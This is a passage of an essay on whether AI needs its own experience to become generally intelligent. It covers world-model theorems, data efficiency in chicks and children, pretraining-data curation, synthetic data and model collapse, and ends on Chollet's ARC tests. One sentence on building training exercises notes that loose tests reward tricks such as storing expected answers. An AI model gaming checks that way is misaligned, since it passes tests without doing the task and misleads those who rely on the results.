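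In 2025, Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved a related theorem for agents whose actions do affect their surroundings. The agent must achieve a wide range of many-step goals at close to the best possible success rate. Suppose such an agent will push 100 glasses once each, and can choose whether to aim for at most k of them to break or for more than k to break. If it switches goals when k is about 30, it is acting as if a push breaks a glass about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every action and situation produces a complete world model, whose error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps in the goals. An agent that only has to achieve immediate goals needn't contain such a model.

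This second theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its surroundings, that there are finitely many states and fixed rules for how they change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A kitchen doesn't meet the first or last condition, since the agent can't see a hairline crack in a glass and can't make a broken glass whole again. No one has shown that any current LLM is reliable enough across enough goals for either theorem to apply.

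Even where the theorems apply, they don't require an agent to get its world model in any particular way. For them to support the view that a learner needs its own experience, records would have to be unable to provide that model.

### Records of other people's experiments

Ma and Narayanan hold that an agent learns causes by acting and getting feedback. But text, unlike the photographs in the example, often describes what somebody did on purpose. If a researcher places hands at random and reports how often the glasses tip, that frequency estimates P(T | do(H)). A model can learn it from the report by ordinary prediction, as it learns any other fact. Medical trials, repair manuals and parents' complaints about broken glasses all contain this kind of information.

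But the record has to show how the action came about, and people have to report failures as well as successes. Suppose 100 people try a home remedy for a stain and it works for 30. If 25 of those 30 post about it online, but only 5 of the other 70 do, 83% of the posts describe a success.

Imitating people who knew more than the record shows causes a different problem, which Pedro Ortega and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose a model learns from games in which players saw a ball go under one of two cups and always lifted the correct one. The model isn't given the ball's location, so it picks the left cup half the time. But in its training data the ball was always under the chosen cup, so after picking the left cup, the model predicts with certainty that the ball is there. It treats its own guess as evidence because it has learned what informed players' choices reveal about the ball's location,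 not what its own choices cause. Feedback on the model's own attempts, which reinforcement learning provides, corrects this.

The problem is smaller when the people in the records didn't know the answer either and had to find out. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this case by training agents only to imitate recorded experts in small artificial worlds, where a few variables affected one another in ways that differed from world to world. Each expert first changed the variables to see what happened, then used what it learned to reach a goal.

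The trained agents could do the same in new worlds. They discovered and used causal links absent from their training data, and could apply the strategy to sets of variables they had never seen together. In a more complicated visual world, written explanations helped agents learn which features mattered, even when this couldn't be determined from the recordings alone. A language model trained only to predict text also learned such strategies from a few examples that included explanations and reasoning.

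Passive training was therefore enough to teach a general method of experimenting, which counts against the idea that learners must practise interventions to understand them. But the agents had to run their own experiments when they were tested, because a fixed recording of a new world often wouldn't have shown them which variable to change. The worlds were also very simple, and the experts tested their variables systematically, whereas people who write about their work tend to leave out failed attempts.

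Access to an environment during use is at least as important for general intelligence as access during training. An LLM that has read thousands of debugging sessions can find the cause of a new fault if it can change a line of code and run the program again. If it can only read the error message, it may have to guess among several causes that fit equally well.

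## Why children and animals learn from so little data

Even if records contain most of what a learner needs, an LLM needs far more of them than a child does. This gap matters mainly if general intelligence means learning new skills efficiently, and its size depends a lot on what one counts as data.

### Counting words and bytes

At Ng's estimate of 10 million words a year, a ten-year-old has heard about 100 million words. Children can acquire language from less than that, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Large text collections for training now hold 20 to 30 trillion tokens. A token of English is about three quarters of a word on average, so the larger collection exceeds the child's total by a factor of

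$$\frac{30 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{10^{8}} = 225{,}000$$

A language model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets 150,000 times as much language as a child. Warstadt and colleagues put the gap at only 1,000 to 10,000 times, which fits the smaller training sets of a few years ago.

But a leading model also learns case law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages from this text, and no ten-year-old knows all that. The ratio therefore overstates how much more text a model would need to learn only what a child learns.

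LeCun's objection is that counting words leaves out everything a child sees. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second and that a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four. That gives

$$2 \times 10^{6} \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

Thirty trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes each, come to about 120 trillion bytes. In a February 2026 speech reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun gave a similar figure for all the public text on the internet, arguing that text is too narrow a source.

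But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By this count, a minute spent looking at a blank wall provides 120 megabytes of data, as much as the text of about 200 novels. Vision changes so little from one moment to the next that compression can shrink a video to a hundredth of its original size. The eye removes some of this repetition before the signal reaches the optic nerve, so it is unclear how much of the 10^14 bytes is new information. People born blind receive none of this visual data and still develop full general intelligence. LeCun also says that people upload a similar amount of video to YouTube every half hour, so if bytes were all that mattered, developers could easily give a model as much visual data as a child receives.

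### Chicks raised with a single object

A fairer comparison gives an animal and a machine the same surroundings. Chicks suit this because they can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. In 2013, Justin Wood hatched chicks in the dark and moved them, still in darkness, into separate white chambers with a screen at each end. For a week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual shape that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint on the first conspicuous thing they see, treating it like a mother and staying close to it.

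In the second week, Wood showed each chick its own object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other, and measured how long the chick spent near each. The chick's own object appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new. The unfamiliar object had the same size and colour, and always appeared from the range the chick was used to. So on most trials, the unfamiliar object was more similar, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen before. Even so, 87% of the chicks reliably chose their own object.

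Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, built virtual copies of the chambers and raised 312 artificial agents in them. Each agent had a camera, could move forwards, move backwards or turn, and started with a small convolutional network with random weights. It learned by reinforcement over a million steps, during which one of three curiosity algorithms rewarded it only for seeing something new.

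All the chicks learned to prefer their object to a blank screen, but only 37% of the agents did. Only 5% of the agents recognised the object from new angles, while 21% consistently preferred the wrong object, which looked more like what they had seen in training. The chicks also came to behave much alike, whereas agents with the same design and surroundings developed very different habits. Pak and colleagues speculate that this uniformity is a core signature of biological intelligence.

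This test doesn't separate recognising an object from wanting to be near it. A chick has an inborn tendency to stay near what it knows. The agents got rewards for novelty, which gave them no reason to prefer a familiar object, so some may have recognised their object and gone elsewhere. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) had already found that convolutional networks could learn the recognition task from similar images, which was evidence that seeing wasn't the main problem. Pak and colleagues therefore suspected that the problem lay in the parts of the agent that handle memory, decisions and action.

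### What changed in the later experiments

Wood's group then got much better results from transformers, the type of network that LLMs use. Unlike convolutional networks, transformers have no built-in assumptions about how images are arranged in space. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained them on 80,000 images from the virtual chambers. All of them did at least as well as the chicks, though the smallest scored lower than the rest. The new experiments asked less of the machine than Pak and colleagues had:

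| | Pak and colleagues | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose what to look at | The agent | A script written by the researchers |
| What training rewarded | Finding something new | Giving similar descriptions to successive views |
| How the researchers tested recognition | By which screen the agent approached | By whether a simple classifier could tell the objects apart using the network's output |
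| Help with the test | None | Usually labelled pictures of both objects for the classifier |

The training objective treats time as a teacher. Views a fraction of a second apart usually show the same thing, so the network learns to give them similar embeddings. For an image with embedding z_t, the quantity to minimise is

$$L_t = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+1})/\tau} + e^{s(z_t,\,z_{t+2})/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{s(z_t,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

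Here s measures how similar two embeddings are, the sum in the denominator covers the other images in the batch, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small if the image's embedding is closer to those of the next two images than to the rest. Three images cover 300 milliseconds, about as long as neurons keep firing after an image appears.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, checked whether the classifier's labels had made the task too easy. With labelled pictures from only one range of angles, the networks scored lower but still well above chance. They then dropped the labels and measured how well each network reconstructed pictures of each object. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers reconstructed the object they had been trained on better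 than the unfamiliar one. Most of the models also did well and badly on the same angles as the chicks.

Pandey and colleagues also question whether life with a single object provides so little data. If a brain learns from a new view every 100 milliseconds, it gets 36,000 views in an hour. A chick that sleeps half the time has had about 430,000 views by the end of its first day and 3 million by the end of the week. At that rate, the 80,000 training images equal about four hours of a chick's life. Wood concluded in 2013 that newborn brains already contain machinery for recognising objects from any angle, but his group now thinks a general ability to learn from the order in which things appear would be enough.

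That seems right for this task, but the networks relied heavily on the script, which kept the camera centred on the object while moving around the chamber, then tilted and turned the camera in every direction at each stop. The networks therefore learned from a thorough, well-planned set of views, and never had to find the object or decide to approach it.

### Language on a child's budget

The BabyLM challenge similarly compares language learning by limiting the amount of text. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) describes three tracks. Two supply fixed collections of 10 million and 100 million words that resemble what children hear and read. The third limits only the amount of text and lets teams choose the text or add other material, such as images. The tests cover grammar and language understanding. In a typical grammar question, a model should give a higher probability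 to "the glasses on the table are full" than to the same sentence with "is" instead of "are".

The first round received more than 30 entries. The best, which used a design called LTG-BERT, scored higher on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. A few tens of millions of words therefore seem to be enough to learn much of English grammar, even for a network that starts with random weights. That is too little text to learn the range of knowledge that people use LLMs for, and the tests don't measure whether a model can hold a conversation or reason like a ten-year-old.

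These models could also go over the same 100 million words many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries in the 2024 round tended to score higher when they used more computation, and that the winner learned to predict words both from the preceding words alone and from the words on both sides. The 2025 round limited models to ten passes through the data and added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a teacher.

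In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University reported training a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one boy had worn on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1% of his waking hours in that period. From about 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, the model learned to give similar embeddings to frames and words that occurred together. Given a word such as "ball" and four frames from the boy's videos, it picked the matching frame 62% of the time, while guessing would have scored 25%. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only about five percentage points higher than the model.

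Some words can be learned from very little data, without any mechanism specific to language. But the main test covered only 22 categories, and people had already transcribed the speech. The model's accuracy fell to 35% on clean photographs of objects it hadn't seen, whereas a two-year-old who knows the word "ball" can usually apply it to a new ball.

### Four explanations of the remaining gap

Inherited structure saves data. In experiments from 2024, Pandey and colleagues tested convolutional networks before any training. A 10-layer network scored 60% with the help of a classifier, and a 34-layer network scored 76%, because each layer adds built-in assumptions about space. Training raised the smaller network to 89% but improved the larger one by only four points. Structure can therefore replace some learning, though the network with less structure performed better after training.

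Some animals also seem to start with expectations that experience doesn't easily change. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) describes chicks raised in a virtual world where objects jumped to another place whenever they were out of sight. The chicks still searched where a hidden object ought to be, just like chicks raised with normal objects, whereas a learner that only fitted its data would have come to expect the jumps.

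Such a head start could come from learning before birth or hatching, rather than from a wiring plan. During that time, waves of spontaneous activity spread across an animal's retina. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves in chicks. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, and each layer responded to a larger area than the one before, as in newborn visual systems. None of this happened when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

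Genes build both the retina that produces the waves and the brain that learns from them, so Pandey and colleagues go too far in concluding that genes needn't play a central part in organising the visual system. A better reading may be that evolution also passes on practice material, which takes up much less of a genome than a list of connections would. The study didn't test whether a network prepared this way then learns faster.

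The simplest evidence that human language depends on inherited structure comes from other apes. In the early 1930s, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua heard much the same speech as the boy but never learned to talk. Apes can't easily make human speech sounds, but apes that were later taught to sign didn't get far with grammar either. So something inherited makes a large difference, though it could be a bigger brain, an interest in other people's speech, or specific knowledge of grammar.

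Richer senses are a less convincing explanation than they appear from LeCun's numbers. Vong's model needed video because its task was to match words with things. But children born blind learn to talk, and no entry in BabyLM's 2024 track for text and images beat the organisers' baseline models, possibly because nobody has yet found a good way for a small model to use images.

The eye may also help by discarding some colour information. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on video from head-mounted cameras worn by adults. The models sorted new objects by colour, whereas people rely mainly on shape. They switched to shape when the researchers randomly altered the colours or turned some images grey during training. Filtering the video through an artificial retina that kept colour only in a tiny central area, roughly as the human eye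 does, had the same effect. With a larger colour area, the models went back to sorting by colour. This supports the claim in *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* that sense organs organise a brain's data, but a programmer can apply the same filter to recorded video.

A learner that chooses its own data could in principle learn from much less of it, because it can look at whatever it is still unsure about. In the same 2025 study, transformers mostly failed to learn about shape when the virtual chick kept its head still, or jumped from place to place without passing through the space between. In one comparison, 9 out of 10 models succeeded with a full range of movement, but only 4 out of 10 did when the camera never moved towards or away from the object. Convolutional networks still learned under nearly all of these restrictions, which is further evidence that built-in structure can make up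 for poorer data.

In all these cases, however, the movements were scripted. Pak and colleagues' agents chose their own movements and did far worse. Moving around seems to produce good data, but choosing where to move seems to help only a learner that chooses well. A fixed routine is good enough in a white box with one object in it. A family kitchen has thousands of things to look at, and a toddler who can point at one and get an adult to name it probably has a real advantage, though none of these experiments measures how large it is.

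The last explanation is that childhood presents things in a helpful order. This could mean that each moment leads smoothly to the next, or that easy material comes before hard material over months and years. There is strong evidence that smoothness matters. Shuffling the images stopped both transformers and convolutional networks from learning about shape, and chicks have trouble recognising objects they have seen move too fast or too jerkily. The repetition that makes LeCun's byte count misleading is therefore useful, because it helps a learner tell which views show the same object.

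There is much less evidence that learning from easy material to hard helps. Many teams in the first BabyLM round ordered their training text this way, and most gained little or nothing. But they fixed the order in advance, while a parent adjusts to the child, for example by explaining a word again when the child looks puzzled.

Most of the apparent data gap in object recognition disappears when researchers count the views a learner sees and keep them in order. The gap in grammar shrinks a great deal when they exclude the text that teaches a model other things. The remaining gap is largest in tasks where a learner has to act or apply a word to something new. Inherited structure probably explains a good part of it, since chicks and children are so consistent, but this is the least useful explanation for engineers deciding what to build.

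### Whether pretraining counts as the model's evolution

Defenders of LLMs also point out that a trained model can often do a new task after three or four examples in its prompt, which is as few as most people need. If pretraining counts as the model's evolution, as Karpathy suggests, those examples are its only experience of the task.

This argument has some merit. When an adult learns a card game in ten minutes, we don't count her childhood or her ancestors' lives as part of the learning time. A fair comparison with a trained model should also leave out the training it received before it was given the new task.

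But Chollet's definition divides skill by priors as well as by experience, so counting the training text as priors instead of experience doesn't make the model more efficient. The model's priors also differ from a human's in size and content. The human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, while the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A model that translates into French after three examples was already trained on millions of pages of French, whereas children are born without any knowledge of the language.

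A better test uses something almost absent from the training text. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any presence on the web. In 2024, Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model could translate from English into Kalamang after receiving a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences in its prompt. It did about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Other researchers later found that nearly all the benefit came from the book's example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. This is still fast learning, but the model had already trained on many other human languages.

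The model also loses what it learned of Kalamang when the conversation ends, whereas a person would remember at least some of it. The reply also barely covers skills that don't closely resemble anything in the training text. To teach a model those skills, developers may have to collect another large dataset, while a child can use the ability to learn she already has.

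## What human curation contributes, and whether it can be automated

When developers collect another dataset to teach a model a new skill, they do part of the model's learning for it. Dupoux and colleagues say that current AI systems have "outsourced" learning to the experts who prepare the data and design the training. If general intelligence depends on this work, it matters whether machines can do it. Most of the evidence concerns breadth, because researchers usually judge a dataset by how well a model trained on it answers many kinds of test questions.

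### One web page on its way into a dataset

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes every step in making FineWeb, a public dataset drawn from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. A snapshot might contain a page where a physics teacher explains why a dropped glass shatters on tiles but often survives on carpet.

1. **Extraction.** The page arrives as HTML code, along with a menu, a cookie notice and some adverts. A program picks out the main text.
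2. **Basic filters.** A blocklist removes adult sites, a small classifier removes pages that don't seem to be in English, and simple rules remove very repetitive text. About 36 trillion tokens remain from all the snapshots, including the teacher's page.
3. **Deduplication.** If two other sites have copied the explanation, the software keeps one of the three versions at random. This leaves 20 trillion tokens.
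4. **Layout rules.** One rule removes pages on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. The teacher's paragraphs pass, but a shop's list of glasses and prices doesn't. After this and similar rules, 15 trillion tokens remain, and these make up FineWeb.
5. **Educational score.** For a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu, a Llama 3 model rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A much smaller model learned to predict the ratings and scored everything else. Pages with at least 3 points stayed, for a total of 1.3 trillion tokens. The teacher's page would probably pass. A forum post about which glasses cracked in somebody's dishwasher probably wouldn't.

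The third step has to catch copies that aren't quite identical. The software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and summarises them with 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. If s is the share of runs that the pages have in common, the probability of this is

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

This is 5% for pages that share half their runs, 77% for pages that share three quarters, and over 99.9% for pages that share nine tenths.

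At first, Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all the snapshots together, starting with the newest. This deleted 90% of the text in a snapshot from 2013, and the remaining 10% was worse than the deleted text, with more adverts and meaningless lists of keywords. Good pages presumably stay online for years, so their older copies were deleted as duplicates. The researchers found the problem by training a model on each part, and then switched to deduplicating each snapshot separately.

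### Comparisons in which only the data changes

To measure what curation contributes, researchers train otherwise identical models on different data. Penedo and colleagues did this with models of 1.7 billion weights. The educational filter raised scores on school science questions from 46% to 57%. It raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing scores 25%.

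Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, turned such comparisons into a contest. Participants choose data from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, while the organisers fix the model and the training method. The organisers also ran 416 experiments of their own. On their main score, 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect:

| Change to the data | Weights in the model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
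| Extracting text from HTML more carefully | 1.4 billion | 20.7 | 24.5 |
| Adding a quality classifier to rule-based filters | 1.4 billion | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Giving the classifier instructions and simple explanations as good examples, instead of Wikipedia | 6.9 billion | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| Adding Wikipedia, books, papers and code to web text the classifier had filtered | 1.4 billion | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The classifier is simple and mainly uses words and pairs of words. The examples of good text used to train it included popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things as if to a five-year-old. The last row is surprising because most people would consider those sources better than web pages. Li and colleagues also found that human quality ratings were of little use for finding good training data. People helped instead by testing many filters and keeping the ones that worked.

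More recent datasets have improved on these. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites 8-billion-weight models that Nvidia trained on a trillion tokens each. Their average over ten tests was 53.2 with FineWeb-Edu, 57.0 with the dataset from DataComp-LM, and 60.1 with Nvidia's own, which includes web text rewritten by models. The difference of about 7 points between the lowest and highest averages was larger than the gain from the new network design the paper was testing. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a lead of 1.8 points over the DataComp-LM dataset after 200 billion tokens, and about the same after a trillion. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the data-curation company DatologyAI reports that its method of rewriting web pages beat Nvidia's synthetic text by 2.6 points and made training 2.7 times as fast.

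All these models are small compared with the leading ones. Some of the gains may also come from making the training text more like the tests. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts Wikipedia and academic papers better than one trained on FineWeb, but it is worse at predicting Reddit and much of the wider web. A filter that raises exam scores can therefore make a model worse at predicting other kinds of text.

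### Why choosing examples well can beat collecting more

Prediction errors usually fall slowly as developers add data. The loss L often follows a power law in the number of training examples P:

$$L \propto P^{-\nu}$$

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) cites a value of 0.095 for ν, the exponent that describes how quickly loss falls as training data increases, in a large language model. With that exponent, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data.

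A simple case shows why random examples become less useful as more are collected. Suppose a glass always breaks when dropped from above a certain height and never from below it, and a learner has to find that height from records of drops between 0 and 100 centimetres. With n random drops, the highest drop that a glass survived and the lowest that broke one will be about 200/n centimetres apart on average. A thousand records therefore narrow the answer to a range of about 0.2 centimetres. Another thousand narrow it by only 0.1 more, because nearly all of them come from heights where the result was already known. The two records closest to the breaking height, one on each side, are as informative as all 1,000, so a curator could throw the rest away.

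Sorscher and colleagues worked out a similar theory for a simple neural network that separates two classes of examples. The error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the curator keeps a smaller fraction of the data as the collection grows, but if the fraction stays the same, the power law eventually returns. They observed errors falling faster than the power law on three image collections. When the starting collection was small, however, keeping the easy examples worked better, because the network had to learn the basics first.

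It is hard to know which examples to keep. To pick the two most useful drops, the curator must already know roughly where glasses start to break. Sorscher and colleagues ranked examples with a partly trained network. In their theory, if this network's dividing line is 10 degrees off, discarding more than about three quarters of a large collection brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is about half. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that such rankings generally fail when 30% or less of the data remains, so they can't beat the power law there. Web filters discard far more and still help, but much of what they discard is spam.

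Well-chosen examples let a learner get by with less data, partly because whoever chose them already knew something about the answer. The examples in a good textbook help in the same way, since its author knows which cases will teach the most.

### Filters matter less with more computing power

Strict filtering makes most sense when developers have only enough computing power to train on a small part of the web. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best fraction of text to keep rises with the amount of computation used for training. In one collection, it grew as the fourth root of the computation, so with ten thousand times as much computation, the best fraction would be ten times as large.

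*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered web text. The unfiltered text was 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, and five filtered versions kept between 2% and 50% of it. The models varied in size and often went through the same text many times. The smallest model did better with four of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered text. Models with at least 330 million weights eventually did best with the unfiltered text, even though the test measured how well they predicted cleaner text.

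Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words were in random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn something from finding "France" and "Paris" on the same page. They predict that training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool could become the best choice at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the estimated amount used to train Grok 4. But their largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than that pool, so the prediction is a long extrapolation.

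The "bitter lesson" refers to a 2019 essay by Sutton, who argued that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. If Mohri and colleagues are right, filters mostly save computation and will eventually become unnecessary. But even unfiltered web pages are a human selection, because somebody decided each was worth writing, or at least generating.

### Demonstrations and exercises

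Filters can only choose from text that already exists, so developers also pay people to write example answers for the later stages of training. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write such answers and to rank answers written by models. People preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, even though the new model had 1.3 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At least for following instructions, a fairly small amount of human work made more difference than size.

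To build an exercise with an automatic checker, a programmer might take a real software bug, make the program run in a sandbox, and write tests that fail until someone fixes the bug. Writing good tests is often the hardest part. If the tests are too loose, training rewards tricks such as storing the expected answers, and if they are too strict, it penalises correct solutions.

Demonstrations teach a model the expert's own method, whereas an exercise only defines success, so the model may find a method that nobody showed it. The expert still decides which problems are worth solving and how to recognise a solution.

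### What never reaches the dataset

People mostly report what worked, even in medicine. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the complete set registered with the US drug regulator. In the published trials, 94% appeared positive, but the regulator's analysis found that only 51% of the registered trials were. Filtering the published papers could not correct this, because many of the failed trials were never published.

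Skilled people also can't always explain what they do. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using only published descriptions, even though these were written by experts for other experts. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Developers can capture some of this unwritten knowledge by filming people at work or asking them to think aloud, but someone first has to suspect that a skill is missing from the records.

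Some problems don't appear in any record because nobody has met them yet, or because they seemed too trivial to mention. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a larger training set can't solve this, since real life keeps changing and always contains unfamiliar cases.

An organism, by contrast, has to deal with whatever happens. A fox may encounter a drought, a new road and a farmer's dog in the same month, and nobody has checked beforehand that foxes can learn to cope with them. The fox also experiences its own failures, so if it misjudges a jump, it finds out immediately, whether or not anyone would think the mistake worth recording.

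But experience that nobody has selected is narrow and repetitive. Most of the fox's days are much alike, and it learns no chemistry from them. An organism's advantage is that it encounters the particular problems it has to solve, including ones no curator would have thought of.

Reinforcement learning gives models some failures of their own, but only in exercises that somebody has built.

### Training on text that models wrote

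Developers have reason to look beyond human writing because they may run out of it. According to The Next Web, Epoch AI estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, and that developers will have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Models can produce as much text as anyone can pay for, but they may reproduce each other's mistakes.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models get worse when each generation trains on the previous one's output, an effect now called model collapse. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval churches with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

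When models train on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. If the next model trains on 1,000 documents written by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. After ten generations of this, the chance that the fact has disappeared is about 84%. Biologists call the same process genetic drift, in which a small population loses rare genes by chance. Mutation can bring a gene back, but a chain of models can recover a lost fact only if new information comes in from outside.

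Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that collapse depends on throwing the human data away. If developers keep it and add each generation's synthetic text to it, the models don't collapse. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they showed why. When new data replaces old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing. When data accumulates, the total error stays below a fixed multiple of the first generation's error:

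$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\dots \approx 1.64$$

This removes the danger of model collapse, but it doesn't make synthetic data a source of new facts. In a March talk, the computational linguist Anna Rogers (2026) said that synthetic data can improve form but not content. A model can write more examples of summaries, for instance, but people have to supply the facts in them.

Some experiments fit this well. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that writing synthetic text from scratch worked worse than every method it tested of rewriting web pages. A rewriting model with only 1.7 billion weights was good enough, which suggests that the value came mostly from the original pages. The study also always mixed the synthetic text with the original data.

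*It's All Training* (2026) went further and trained a model with 600 million weights on synthetic text alone. The model scored 11 to 17 points higher than identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs, even after the other models had received extra training in answering questions. Synthetic text can therefore be much better training data for a small model. But the models that wrote it had learned from human writing, so the experiment doesn't show that human knowledge was unnecessary.

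Rogers's claim is weaker where a computer can check the result, as it did for the proofs AlphaProof found by itself. Sutton and Javed's objection that any program generating synthetic data is tiny compared with the world is also weaker there, but it is stronger for human behaviour. Sutton says there is "no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds". A model can generate complaints from a thousand imaginary customers about a broken glass, but the complaints will follow patterns the model has already learned.

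### Handing the curator's job to a model

Models already do much of the sorting, and the next step is to have them select the sorting method too. *DataOrchestra* (2026) trains a system to choose the right treatment for each document. On mathematical web text, this gave a higher average score across nine science tests than the other curation methods in the study.

In *Data Darwinism Part II*, Mi, Shan and colleagues (2026) had models invent the cleaning rules. For each of eight categories of academic text, one model looked for problems in sample documents, such as broken equations. A second wrote instructions for fixing them, a third applied the instructions to 500 documents, and a fourth rated some of the results from 1 to 10 and explained what was still wrong. The second model then revised the best instructions so far. After 30 rounds, the researchers applied the best instructions to the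 whole collection.

Models with 3 billion weights trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.1 over 18 tests, compared with 40.2 for the uncleaned text and 42.4 for the DataComp-LM dataset. Nobody wrote the cleaning rules by hand. The process that produced them resembles evolution in keeping the best candidate each time, but its changes are deliberate attempts to fix known problems rather than random mutations. People still chose the categories, the rating scale and the 18 tests.

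Researchers have also built exercises automatically. In 2025, John Yang and colleagues presented SWE-smith, which takes working software and introduces faults that make its existing tests fail. It produced about 50,000 repair tasks from 128 projects, far more than people could easily build by hand. But programmers had written the projects and most of the tests for their own purposes.

Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed more of the human material in a 2025 system called Absolute Zero. One model both proposes small programming puzzles and solves them, and a computer runs the programs to check the answers. The model earns a reward for proposing puzzles that it solves only some of the time, and the reward is larger for harder puzzles. As it improves, it has to invent harder puzzles to keep earning rewards. It did better on coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of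 thousands of examples that people had chosen.

Absolute Zero began with a pretrained language model, so it still depended on human text. Its puzzles also had to have answers that a computer could check by running a program. The same method wouldn't work for judging whether a eulogy is moving or a business plan is sensible, because no program can reliably check the answers.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* considers whether the need for human experts would stop AI systems from rapidly improving their successors. It argues that a shortage of good data would slow this but not prevent it, because better training methods get the same abilities from less data, and AI systems could try some real tasks and learn from the results. This seems plausible for tasks with quick and clear results, but less so where the results take years, as with a medical treatment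 or a change to a school system.

AI companies provide the most direct evidence of how much of this work models now do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure, so it could be too high if they overestimate Claude's contribution. Claude also works under human supervision. A model can lead a project by designing the experiments and writing the code while people decide what the next model should be able to do. That decision determines which data and exercises count as good.

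## Whether these systems can handle unfamiliar problems

When developers know what tasks a model will have to do, they can collect data and build exercises for those tasks. A high score may then reflect their preparation more than the model's ability to deal with something new. That ability is close to what Chollet calls general intelligence, which he defines as efficiency at acquiring new skills and has designed tests to measure.

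### Why Chollet wants tests that nobody can prepare for

One of Chollet's examples from 2019 is OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. It had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years, in a version of the game with only a few of the usual characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took players who weren't champions only days to find reliable ways to win. Chollet concludes that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase it with more practice or data. A test of intelligence should therefore use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers.

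His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has a different rule, such as filling every closed outline with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule from a few before-and-after pairs of grids and apply it to another grid. The test remained hard for about five years, but ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists several models at 98.5%.

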